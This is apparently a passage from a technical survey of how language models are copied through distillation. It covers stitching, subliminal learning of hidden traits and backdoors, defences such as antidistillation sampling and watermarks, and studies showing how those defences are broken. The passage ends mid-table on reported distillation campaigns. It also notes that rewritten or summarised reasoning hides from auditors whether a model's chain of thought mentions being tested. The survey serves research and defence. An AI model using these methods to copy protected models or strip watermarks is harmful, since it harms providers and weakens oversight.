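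Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also objects that such comparisons change both the scale of the structure and whether the measure depends on exact geometry at once. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that newer models still follow the original trend if the captions are clean and informative.

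Herbst and colleagues found much closer agreement within one kind of data than between pictures and text, and someone copying a language model would start from another language model. However, this similarity may be a poor guide to what the models can do, since two models can represent a question similarly without being equally able to solve it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were even more similar than trained ones, which means much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. In the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers before the model settles on an answer, and was highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

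### Joining one model to another

A more practical test of similarity is model stitching. Researchers run the first layers of one model, convert its hidden states with a small trained map h, and run the remaining layers of another:

F(x) = g_late(h(f_early(x)))

If the combined model works, the two representations are compatible at that point. This test can give a different result from a similarity score. *NinaXander* (2026) describes earlier work on image models in which similarity measures did not reliably reflect how well the stitched network performed.

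In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined language models of the same family with linear maps. They trained the maps to reproduce hidden states and kept both models frozen. The table gives log-perplexity on web text, where lower is better. In the last column, the maps convert the larger model's hidden states to the smaller model's width and back before the larger model continues.

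| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller | Larger, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The stitched models clearly worked, but none did better than the smaller model alone. The larger model's late layers could not make up for what the smaller model's early layers had missed, and its early layers did not improve the results of the smaller model's late layers. Maps trained directly on next-token prediction might have done better. In vision, *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined independently trained models and consistently improved on its baselines, which suggests that each model contributed something the other lacked.

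Individual features transfer more easily. Chen and colleagues moved a sparse autoencoder from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one and continued training it there. It reached about 90% of explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch. A linear probe trained on the smaller model also worked on the larger model's converted hidden states, with accuracy close to that of a probe trained on the larger model.

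They also tested steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. Vectors for changing the language of a reply transferred well between the two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from the one- and three-billion versions, despite their different widths. Each transfer was between models of the same family, so these results are the best that someone whose student is unrelated to the teacher could expect.

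### Translating embeddings without paired texts

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) studies less closely related models, in this case encoders. Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million embeddings from each of two encoders. The two sets came from different texts, so the training data included no two embeddings of the same text.

vec2vec converts each encoder's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other encoder's space. Its training rewards translations that a second network cannot tell from real embeddings. It also requires an embedding to survive a round trip between the two spaces, and the similarities between texts to stay the same after translation. Without the last two requirements, or the comparison in the shared space, the translator failed.

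To test it, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings to each translation belonged to the same text. The first two result columns are for the kind of text used in training.

| Encoders | No translation | vec2vec | vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 0% | 99% | 51% |
| GTE to GTR | 0% | 91% | 12% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 1% |
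| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% | 54% |

GTE and E5 both started from BERT, and their embeddings matched without any translation, so the other pairs are better evidence of a shared structure. That structure was much harder to find in medical text. Two of the encoders could not be linked to CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text. Almost none of their texts matched in either direction.

The translated vectors were also less exact than the matching results suggest. Vectors translated from GTE to GTR had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the correct embeddings. A simpler method that matched almost no texts correctly still reached 0.70, because embeddings from the same encoder tend to point in similar directions.

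The translator matched 81% of texts with as few as 50,000 embeddings from GTE, the unfamiliar encoder. It matched 92% with a million, but only 1% with 10,000. Someone copying a model would have an easier task, because they know which text produced each vector. But a translator only converts what an encoder has already computed, so it does not give the copier's own model any of the teacher's abilities.

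### What matching costs

The last column of the stitching table shows the effect of a difference in width. Squeezing hidden states through the smaller model raised log-perplexity by only 0.04 for GPT-2, but by 0.30 for Gemma. A difference in depth also means choosing which layers to pair. Chen and colleagues tried the larger model's layers on a small sample and chose the one that correlated best with the smaller model's layer. This takes little compute but requires access to many of the teacher's layers.

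Different tokenizers are harder to deal with. If the teacher reads "unhelpful" as one token and the student reads it as "un", "help" and "ful", the teacher has one hidden state for the word and the student has three. The copier could match only the student's state at "ful", since the earlier two don't reflect the whole word, but would then have fewer targets. *Convergence Without Understanding* found almost no similarity between models at the embedding layer because their vocabularies differ. Similarity appeared only in the middle layers.

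The regressor can also do the student's work for it. Suppose the student's hidden state is (a, b) and the teacher's is (2a, a + b). The regressor

r(s₁, s₂) = (2s₁, s₁ + s₂)

brings the loss to zero, and the student learns nothing. If the teacher's second number is a + b + c, where c is something the student does not yet represent, only the error in c is left to train the student. When c accounts for 1% of the variance, the regressor can remove 99% of the loss before the student learns anything new. Chen and colleagues' maps are an example of this, since they brought the hidden states of two models closer without changing either model.

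The more alike two models already are, the more of the loss a regressor can remove by itself. With fixed maps like Yang and colleagues', any later improvement has to come from changes in the student.

A large difference in ability creates another problem, the capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately strong one. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found this pattern in language models with several distillation methods and datasets. Sarkar and Deka propose that a student needs a minimum width to represent the teacher's features, which could be one cause. The gap would matter to anyone trying to copy a frontier model into a much smaller one, whether from hidden states or from text.

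### Students that fail to match their teachers

Students often fail to match a teacher even when they have the capacity to. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students with the same design as their teachers, using only the teachers' outputs. On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test pictures. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80%, even with many artificial pictures added to its training.

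More varied training data slightly improved the student's agreement with its teacher on new pictures, but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training pictures. The student's failure to match the teacher even on the training pictures suggests that optimisation is the main obstacle. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training pictures after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

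Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights in the blend, the student still ended far from the teacher. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training did not raise agreement on test pictures, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights.

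The hidden states of these students were nevertheless very similar to the teacher's, with CKA between 0.88 and 0.95 in the three parts of the network. Yet the models gave different answers on almost a quarter of test pictures. A student could therefore have a high similarity score and still often answer differently from its teacher. If optimisation is the obstacle, training on hidden states layer by layer might help, but Stanton and colleagues did not test this.

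Students that agreed less with their teacher were sometimes more accurate when the teacher was a single network of the same design. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a closer connection between agreement and accuracy on small datasets, where students that gained more from distillation also agreed more with their teachers, though never completely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* found only a weak relation between agreement and performance in language models.

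### Subliminal learning

A student that starts very close to its teacher can pick up more than the training data seems to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

1. A prompt makes the teacher prefer owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the preference.
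3. A student made from the same base model trains on the numbers.
4. The student then also prefers owls.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in several OpenAI models and a Qwen model. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors. The prompt shifts the teacher's hidden states in a direction that makes owls more likely and also has small, arbitrary effects on its numbers. For example, it might make 87 slightly more common. A student with the same base can easily learn to produce 87 more often by shifting its hidden states in the same direction, which also makes owls more likely. In another model, the direction that favours 87 has no connection with owls. When the researchers undid the student's shift in this direction, more than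 half of its preference for owls disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the signal is in a few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions.

This fits Stanton and colleagues' results, although they found no benefit from shared initial weights. Their teacher had moved a long way from those weights during training. In subliminal learning, the shared starting point is a fully trained model, and the teacher differs from it only by a prompt or some fine-tuning, so the student begins near the teacher's final state.

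Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters and trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base improved from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when both models changed only their attention weights. A Nemotron student reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. It could learn the task, since direct training raised it to 80.9%.

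Token probabilities made the transfer much more efficient. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number sequences did so 23.5% of the time. A student trained only on sampled numbers reached at most 17.0% with 50 times as many sequences, though it had a different teacher.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base. They trained many small students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted a success when a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

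| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared, which any model can learn. Random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's produced 40–92% of the effect between identical Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

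When the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But these probabilities can carry the preference directly, because the teacher may give the animal's name a higher probability. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

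A copier who starts from a different base model than the teacher's should therefore expect to learn little from the teacher's unrelated outputs. They would need its answers to programming tasks to copy its programming ability, and its answers about medicine to copy its medical knowledge. Their model is also less likely to pick up the teacher's hidden preferences or backdoors. Training on hidden states might transfer more than training on text, since some steering vectors still work after a linear map converts them for use in another model, but the successful cases involved models of the same family.

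If a company built its closed model by fine-tuning a public one, however, a copier who identifies the public model can start from its weights. The student's hidden states will then already be close to the teacher's, without a regressor.

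## Altering what is returned so that students learn less

A provider can't control which model a copier starts from, but it can alter what it returns. A useful alteration has to harm a student's training much more than it harms ordinary customers. This is hardest when the customers are safety researchers, who need the same reasoning and hidden states that a copier wants.

### Nasty teachers

An early version of this defence worked on image classifiers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained what they called nasty teachers, which put the right class first about as often as normal classifiers but spread the remaining probability misleadingly. The researchers trained a normal network, froze it, and then trained a second network with

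loss = CE(y, p) − ω τ² KL(p_τ ‖ n_τ)

Here y is the correct class, p and n are the probabilities from the nasty teacher and the normal network, and the subscript τ marks probabilities softened at temperature τ. The first term keeps the nasty teacher accurate. The minus sign makes the second term reward disagreement with the normal network. Its weight ω is at most 0.01, so the disagreement rarely changes the top answer. On a picture of a cat, a normal network might give "dog" a small probability, while a nasty teacher might give it to "truck".

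The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The normal teacher scored 77.44% and the nasty one 77.42%.

| Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 79.03 | 74.81 |

MobileNetV2 learned almost nothing, while the strongest student lost less than three points. A year later, *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) got around this protection, improving learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%.

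The defence would probably also do little to stop a copier who sees hidden states. When Ma, Chen and colleagues plotted the values that enter the final layer, the classes were about as far apart in the nasty teacher as in the normal one. They concluded that the training had mainly changed the final layer's weights, so the layers below it still hold a good representation to copy.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It describes extra training that makes Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B harder to distil, while their own test scores stay about the same or rise slightly.

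### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks each token but leaves its weights alone. The provider doesn't know which student model a copier will use, so it tests each token's effect on its own small model, the proxy student.

1. Measure the proxy's loss ℓ on a task the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics problems, and calculate the gradient g of that loss with respect to the proxy's weights θ.
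2. Save a second copy of the proxy with the weights θ + εg, which make it slightly worse at the task.
3. For every possible next token, compare the probabilities that the two copies give it: Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε.
4. Pick the next token with a probability proportional to exp(log p_T / τ + λΔ), where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

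A token has a positive Δ if the worsened proxy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Training on such a token raises the proxy's loss. One training step on a token moves the weights by a small multiple of ∇log p, which changes the loss in proportion to ∇ℓ · ∇log p. Moving the weights along ∇ℓ changes log p in proportion to the same product, and step 3 measures this change. The provider can therefore score the whole vocabulary by running the proxy twice, instead of trying a training step for each token.

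Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two possible next words, with τ = 1, and λΔ is −0.2 for the first word and 0.6 for the second. Their weights become 0.7 × e^(−0.2) = 0.573 and 0.3 × e^(0.6) = 0.547, so the second word's probability rises from 30% to 49%. A word to which the teacher assigns a very low probability would usually stay unlikely.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with a seven-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The teacher could still answer 70% of the problems correctly while producing reasoning that made the student perform worse than it did without distillation. When the researchers instead raised the temperature to make the teacher's choices more random, the student did as badly only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

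These defenses still make the teacher much less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student loses about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20%. Few providers would accept that loss in a paid product. The text can also become harder to follow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the reasoning switches language or breaks into meaningless fragments before reaching a correct answer.

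### Newer methods and harder tests

Several methods from 2026 try to lower this price. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, blend the teacher's probabilities T with the proxy student's probabilities P:

p ∝ T^(1−γ) × P^γ

The defence most reduces the probabilities of tokens that the teacher rates far higher than the proxy does, because a student would learn most from them. For example, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the proxy gives both 0.5, and γ = 0.5, the first token's probability falls to 0.75. Allouah and colleagues report that running the defence takes about 1.6 times the resources of running the teacher alone, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing defence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims instead for alterations that are harder to notice.

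In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning. Students trained on the rewritten text scored below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems, a drop of up to 61.3% compared with students trained on the original. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other.

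That improvement would be hard to repeat for a frontier model. The teacher had seven billion parameters and the rewriting model had 120 billion, so the larger model could correct the smaller one's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better one to do the rewriting. Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting can make the reasoning considerably less readable.

Most of these methods look weaker when tested against a more capable copier. Libon and colleagues describe a copier by the number of queries it can send, the number of different prompts it has and what the provider's interface allows. When they changed only these assumptions, the student lost a few per cent of its accuracy to antidistillation sampling instead of about 40%. They also point out that honest customers ask again when a defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so the provider can't easily forbid extra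 queries. Allouah and colleagues found that students that adapted to the altered text were about 50% more accurate than the usual tests suggest.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the copier keeps training the student after distillation, as a company building a product would. They used three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the further training let the students almost catch up with one that had learned from unaltered text. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it also made the teacher nearly useless.

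Javaheri and colleagues found the same weakness in reasoning summaries, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return in place of the full chain of thought. After further training, students that had learned with the help of summaries did about as well as those that had learned from full reasoning. All the students had three billion parameters or fewer and worked on mathematics, so the result may not hold for larger models or other tasks. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues did not test their rewriting against this kind of further training. They tested it against two other countermeasures, and both made the student worse.

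Javaheri and colleagues doubt that altering single replies can ever stop a determined copier. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and a student model can learn from the same steps. They think looking for patterns across many queries is more promising.

Altered reasoning is much less useful to auditors than the original. An auditor checking whether a model's chain of thought mentions being tested needs the model's original words. A summary may leave out such a mention, and a rewriting model that corrects mistakes would show the auditor reasoning that the audited model never produced. A provider could turn the defence off for auditors, but the original reasoning would then be unprotected if an auditor's data leaked.

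Altering the text also does not alter the hidden states. Antidistillation sampling changes only the choice of token, so the final hidden states would still reveal the teacher's normal logits.

### Disguising, blurring and shrinking vectors

A provider that wants to return hidden states or embeddings therefore has to alter the vectors themselves. One apparently natural disguise is to multiply every vector t by a secret invertible matrix A. But suppose a student has the hidden state s and a linear regressor R, so that Rs is its estimate of t. Then

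‖At − (AR)s‖ = ‖A(t − Rs)‖

If Rs equals t, then ARs equals the disguised vector At, so a student that can fit the original vectors exactly can also fit the disguised ones. The converse holds because A has an inverse. Training finds AR without anyone having to know A. If the fit is imperfect, A only changes which errors count most. For example, if A doubles the first dimension, squared errors there count four times as much. Adding a constant to every vector makes no difference if the regressor has a constant term.

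Disguising t as At does little to hinder a researcher either. A linear probe with weights w gives the same output on At if its weights are changed to wA⁻¹, and a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs t as Df can reconstruct At as (AD)f with the same active features. But the researcher would lose tools that depend on the original coordinates, such as the logit lens, so a secret matrix could inconvenience an auditor more than a copier.

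*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) applies a different secret transformation to each customer's embeddings, which makes it harder for several accounts to pool them. Its main defence is to lower the quality of the embeddings as a customer's queries cover more of the encoder's space. Ordinary customers tend to have data on a few subjects, while a copier needs variety. This could work well for customers such as a shop that sorts its product descriptions. But a researcher training a sparse autoencoder also needs varied text and would look like a copier.

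Random noise of mean zero doesn't change what the student should learn. If ξ is the noise and r is the student's prediction, then on average

E‖t + ξ − r‖² = ‖t − r‖² + E‖ξ‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so the best prediction is still t. Noise only makes the student need more data to find it. If the errors in a linear fit already have a variance of 1, adding noise with a variance of 3 means the copier needs about four times as many vectors for the same precision.

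Noise in the returned vectors puts a researcher who uses a probe at a disadvantage, because the probe takes those vectors as inputs. The researcher can average out the noise while training the probe, but not when reading a single hidden state to see what the model represented at that moment.

Dziedzic and colleagues measured how adding noise to an image encoder's embeddings affects legitimate users and copiers. The legitimate user trained a small classifier on the noisy embeddings, and the copier trained a student encoder on 9,000 of them. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

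| Spread of noise | User, mean 0 | Copier, mean 0 | User, mean 10 | Copier, mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

Noise with a mean of zero hurt both about equally. Noise with a mean of 10 lowered the copier's score by nearly ten points, and increasing the spread of the noise added little to that loss. The loss probably came from the constant 10 added to every number. This copier compared the vectors directly, but a regressor with a constant term could have absorbed the shift.

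Dziedzic and colleagues also considered adding noise designed to mislead a copier without harming the user's results. The provider would have to simulate both the copier and the user, and would need to know the user's task. This is especially unrealistic for interpretability research, where researchers often look for properties that nobody has named in advance. Another of their defences spoils the reply when a query closely resembles an earlier one. It lowered the copier's accuracy from 53.1% to between 41% and 45%, and the user's by less than two points. However, researchers often compare prompts that differ by a single word, and this defence would spoil those comparisons.

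Rounding also removes less information than it seems to. If the numbers in a hidden state have a variance of 1 and lie between −4 and 4, four bits each allow 16 values spaced 0.5 apart. The rounding error then has a variance of about 0.5²/12 = 0.02, or 2% of the original. Speech researchers compress their teachers' vectors far more to save storage. *Predicting Multi-Codebook Vector Quantization Indexes for Knowledge Distillation* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces each vector with a short list of codes and trains the student to predict the codes. *Enhancing Fully Formatted End-to-End Speech Recognition with Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives an example with eight codes of eight bits each, or 8 bytes in total. A hidden state of the Gemma teacher takes 5,120 bytes at 16 bits per number. The codes come from a compression method built to preserve information, so they are more useful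 to a student than equally coarse rounding would be.

Returning fewer dimensions destroys information, because a matrix that turns 2,560 numbers into 256 has no inverse. But a small student may not need the lost information. Gupta and Karmalkar's student, for example, benefited from a teacher's layer that a random matrix had already shrunk. Researchers' needs vary more. A probe for one property works if the remaining dimensions still reflect that property, but removing dimensions can do more harm to a sparse autoencoder. In Pythia-410M, an average token had about 218 active features, and 100 numbers could not determine 218 activations even if the researcher knew which features were active.

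The provider can also keep the vectors and return only statistics. To fit a simple linear probe, a researcher needs the average hidden state for each of two groups of texts and the covariances between dimensions. For the Gemma teacher, this comes to about 3.3 million numbers, however many texts the researcher uses. A copier can't use these statistics to train a student to match individual hidden states. Once the probe is ready, the provider can run it and return one score per token.

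Returning only probe scores is the best compromise for a researcher who already knows what to measure, but the provider must limit the number of different probes. The scores of 2,560 independent linear probes on the same token would determine its whole hidden state, just as full logits do. Probe scores are less suitable for exploratory work, such as training a new sparse autoencoder, which requires the individual vectors. The researcher could train the autoencoder on the provider's machines and take away only its dictionary, which describes the teacher's features without giving a student any text paired with a hidden state.

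### Proving that someone made a copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the teacher's replies that a student picks up when it is trained on them. It doesn't prevent the training, but it lets the provider show later that the student was trained on the teacher's replies.

EmbMarker, which Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Are You Copying My Model?*, was the first watermark for embedding services. The provider chooses a secret target vector w and 20 trigger words, each found in 0.5–1% of texts. If a text contains k trigger words, the customer receives

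e′ = [(1 − Q)e + Qw] / ‖(1 − Q)e + Qw‖, where Q = min(k, 4)/4

Here e is the original embedding. If e = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and the text has one trigger word, Q is 1/4 and the customer receives (0.95, 0.32). Most texts contain no trigger words and keep their original embedding. A student trained on enough of the returned embeddings also learns to move its own embeddings towards w when a text contains trigger words.

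To check a suspected copy, the provider sends it texts made entirely of trigger words and texts without any, then tests whether the embeddings of the trigger texts are closer to w. In Peng and colleagues' tests on each of four datasets, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below 0.00001. The watermark lowered the accuracy of customers' classifiers by at most 0.2 points.

Later work has repeatedly weakened such watermarks. *WARDEN* (2024) shows that EmbMarker is vulnerable and replaces its single target vector with several. *WET* (2024) shows that paraphrasing weakens watermarks based on trigger words, and *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) criticises designs that ignore a text's meaning. Researchers are still proposing replacements, including one in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen,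 Liang and colleagues, 2026).

WET multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix. This doesn't prevent copying, for the reason given above, but is meant to let the provider detect it, because the student learns the transformation too. If applying the inverse matrix to a suspected copy's embeddings gives back the provider's originals, the copy must have learned from the service.

Other watermarks use text. In the method that Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) extend in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a "green" share γ of the vocabulary, and the provider makes green tokens slightly more likely. A student trained on the text acquires a weak preference for them. If it picks green tokens a share g of the time in n different contexts, and g is above γ, the probability of this happening by chance is at most

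exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ = 0.5 and g = 0.52, this bound is 0.45 for 1,000 contexts, which is too high to prove anything, but 0.0003 for 10,000. Xu, Robey and colleagues adapted antidistillation sampling to favour the green tokens that a proxy student would learn most readily. This lowered the bound from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy on mathematics problems. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues instead hid a secret phrase and response in 10% of the rewritten reasoning. With 20 test queries, they recognised at least 99% of copies and wrongly accused at most 2% of other models.

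Proof of copying is useful against a company that a court can reach, but it doesn't remove a copy that is already in use. It would deter researchers more, because the provider knows who they are and has a contract with them. The provider could also give each research group a different watermark to trace a leak.

It is unclear whether watermarking would work for hidden states. EmbMarker and WET can identify a copy that returns embeddings, but a language model trained on hidden states returns text. The student may learn the watermark in its regressor, which the copier discards after training. Dziedzic and colleagues built a mark into the teacher itself by training an image encoder so that its embeddings also revealed which way a picture had been rotated. A small classifier trained on that encoder could identify the rotation from copies' embeddings 55–64% of the time when the copier had not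 used rotated pictures, compared with about 50% for an unrelated encoder. A developer would have to build such a mark into a language model during training, and the provider could find it in a student only if it appeared in the student's text.

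## Volume, bandwidth and detection

Hidden states take up thousands of times as much space as text. A provider could look for copying by monitoring how much data leaves its servers, or slow copying by limiting that amount. But honest researchers may need as many hidden states as a copier, and a limit would slow them down too.

### The size of a billion tokens

A hypothetical model has 100 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers, each stored in 2 bytes, so one hidden state takes 32,768 bytes. A token's identifier, which is its number in the vocabulary, takes 3 bytes. Each of the 128 highest logits takes 5 bytes, 3 for the token's identifier and 2 for the value. Each active sparse feature takes 4 bytes, 2 for its place in a dictionary of up to 65,536 features and 2 for its value.

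The table shows the total amount of data for one billion tokens and the time it takes to send it over a line with no other traffic. A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes.

| Data returned | Bytes per token | Total | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token identifiers | 3 | 3 GB | 24 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 100 active features, one layer | 400 | 400 GB | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
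| Top-128 logits | 640 | 640 GB | 85 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Hidden states, one layer | 32,768 | 33 TB | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Hidden states, all layers | 3.3 million | 3.3 PB | 10 months | 30 days |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, full logits would take up 200 TB, six times as much as the final layer's hidden states. Anyone with the output matrix can calculate the logits from those hidden states.

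The hidden states from one layer take up 33 TB, which fits on two large hard drives, so they would not be hard to take. But downloading them would fill a 1-gigabit line for three days, and a provider that monitors its outgoing traffic should notice that. Hidden states from all 100 layers would fill more than a hundred such drives, and few customers could download that much without a special arrangement.

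These totals shrink quickly if the copier can do with less detail.

| Reduction | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 TB | 3.3 PB |
| 4 bits per number instead of 16 | 8.2 TB | 819 TB |
| One token in 100 | 328 GB | 33 TB |
| One token in 100, at 4 bits per number | 82 GB | 8.2 TB |
| One average vector per 1,000-token passage | 33 GB | 3.3 TB |
| Eight one-byte codes per hidden state | 8 GB | 800 GB |

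Sampling one token in 100 still leaves ten million complete vectors per layer, slightly more than the number of embeddings Tamber and colleagues bought from each company. Rounding to 4 bits may lose only about 2% of the variance, as calculated earlier. Averaging loses more, because it leaves one vector for a whole passage. The eight codes, a kind that speech researchers use to store their teacher models' vectors, would reduce all 100 layers to little more than the size of the top-128 logits. But such a short code may preserve too little of a hidden state with 16,384 numbers.

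A copier who gets vectors through an interface has to download them in the format the provider chooses, so compressing them after downloading them saves disk space but not bandwidth. Compression becomes a problem for the provider when outsiders can run their own code next to the model, or when the provider compresses the vectors itself to save money.

If a provider let each customer download 10 GB a day, a customer could collect the text of 3.3 billion tokens, the top-128 logits for 16 million tokens, or one layer's hidden states for 305,000 tokens. At that rate, downloading one layer's hidden states for a billion tokens would take nine years. A limit on bytes therefore severely restricts copying from hidden states but hardly restricts copying from text.

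### What it costs to record activations

A model normally discards its hidden states after using them. To return them, the provider has to move them off the graphics processor while the model is running, which could slow down the service for everyone. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* measured this slowdown for DMI-Lib, the recording tool described earlier, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. DMI-Lib first copies each value into a buffer on the graphics processor. A separate process then moves it to main memory while the model keeps running.

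| Values recorded | Work the model was doing | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Logits and every layer's hidden state | Stored requests, in batches | 1.0–3.3% |
| Seven values in every layer | Stored requests, in batches | 0.4–6.8% |
| Every layer's hidden state | Live requests, moderate load | About 6% on average |
| A small selection | Reading prompts only | 12.9–31.6% |
| All 325 available values, including attention maps | Reading prompts only | 575–726% |

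A model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, so it produces hidden states fastest when it is only reading. Attention maps add much more data, because their size grows with the square of the passage's length. In the last row, the data came faster than the link to main memory could carry it, and the work took seven to eight times as long. When DMI-Lib skipped some of the requests, one such slowdown fell from 692% to 56%.

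How a provider records values matters as much as how many it records. Standard PyTorch hooks, which interrupt the model to copy each value, slowed it by 34% to 60% when they recorded the same seven values per layer. DMI-Lib can also prioritise chosen requests when the link is overloaded, so a provider could favour those from an approved researcher.

These tests measured copying from the graphics processor to the same computer's memory. For a small model, recording the hidden states adds little overhead, and the likelier bottleneck is the network needed to send them to an outsider. With DMI-Lib running, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about 7.3 milliseconds to write each token. Its 32 layers produce 262,144 bytes of hidden states per token, or about 36 million bytes a second for each conversation, so four simultaneous conversations would more than fill a 1-gigabit line. The tests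 did not cover a model of frontier size, but the slowdown stayed between 1.7% and 3.3% when the 14-billion-parameter model was split across several processors, which suggests that the method could work for larger ones.

### The output-only campaigns

The copiers that American developers have caught worked from the models' text output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of exchanging over 16 million prompts and replies with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, also describes a larger campaign that Anthropic disclosed in June and attributed to operators linked to Alibaba.

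| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities the requests aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of tools |
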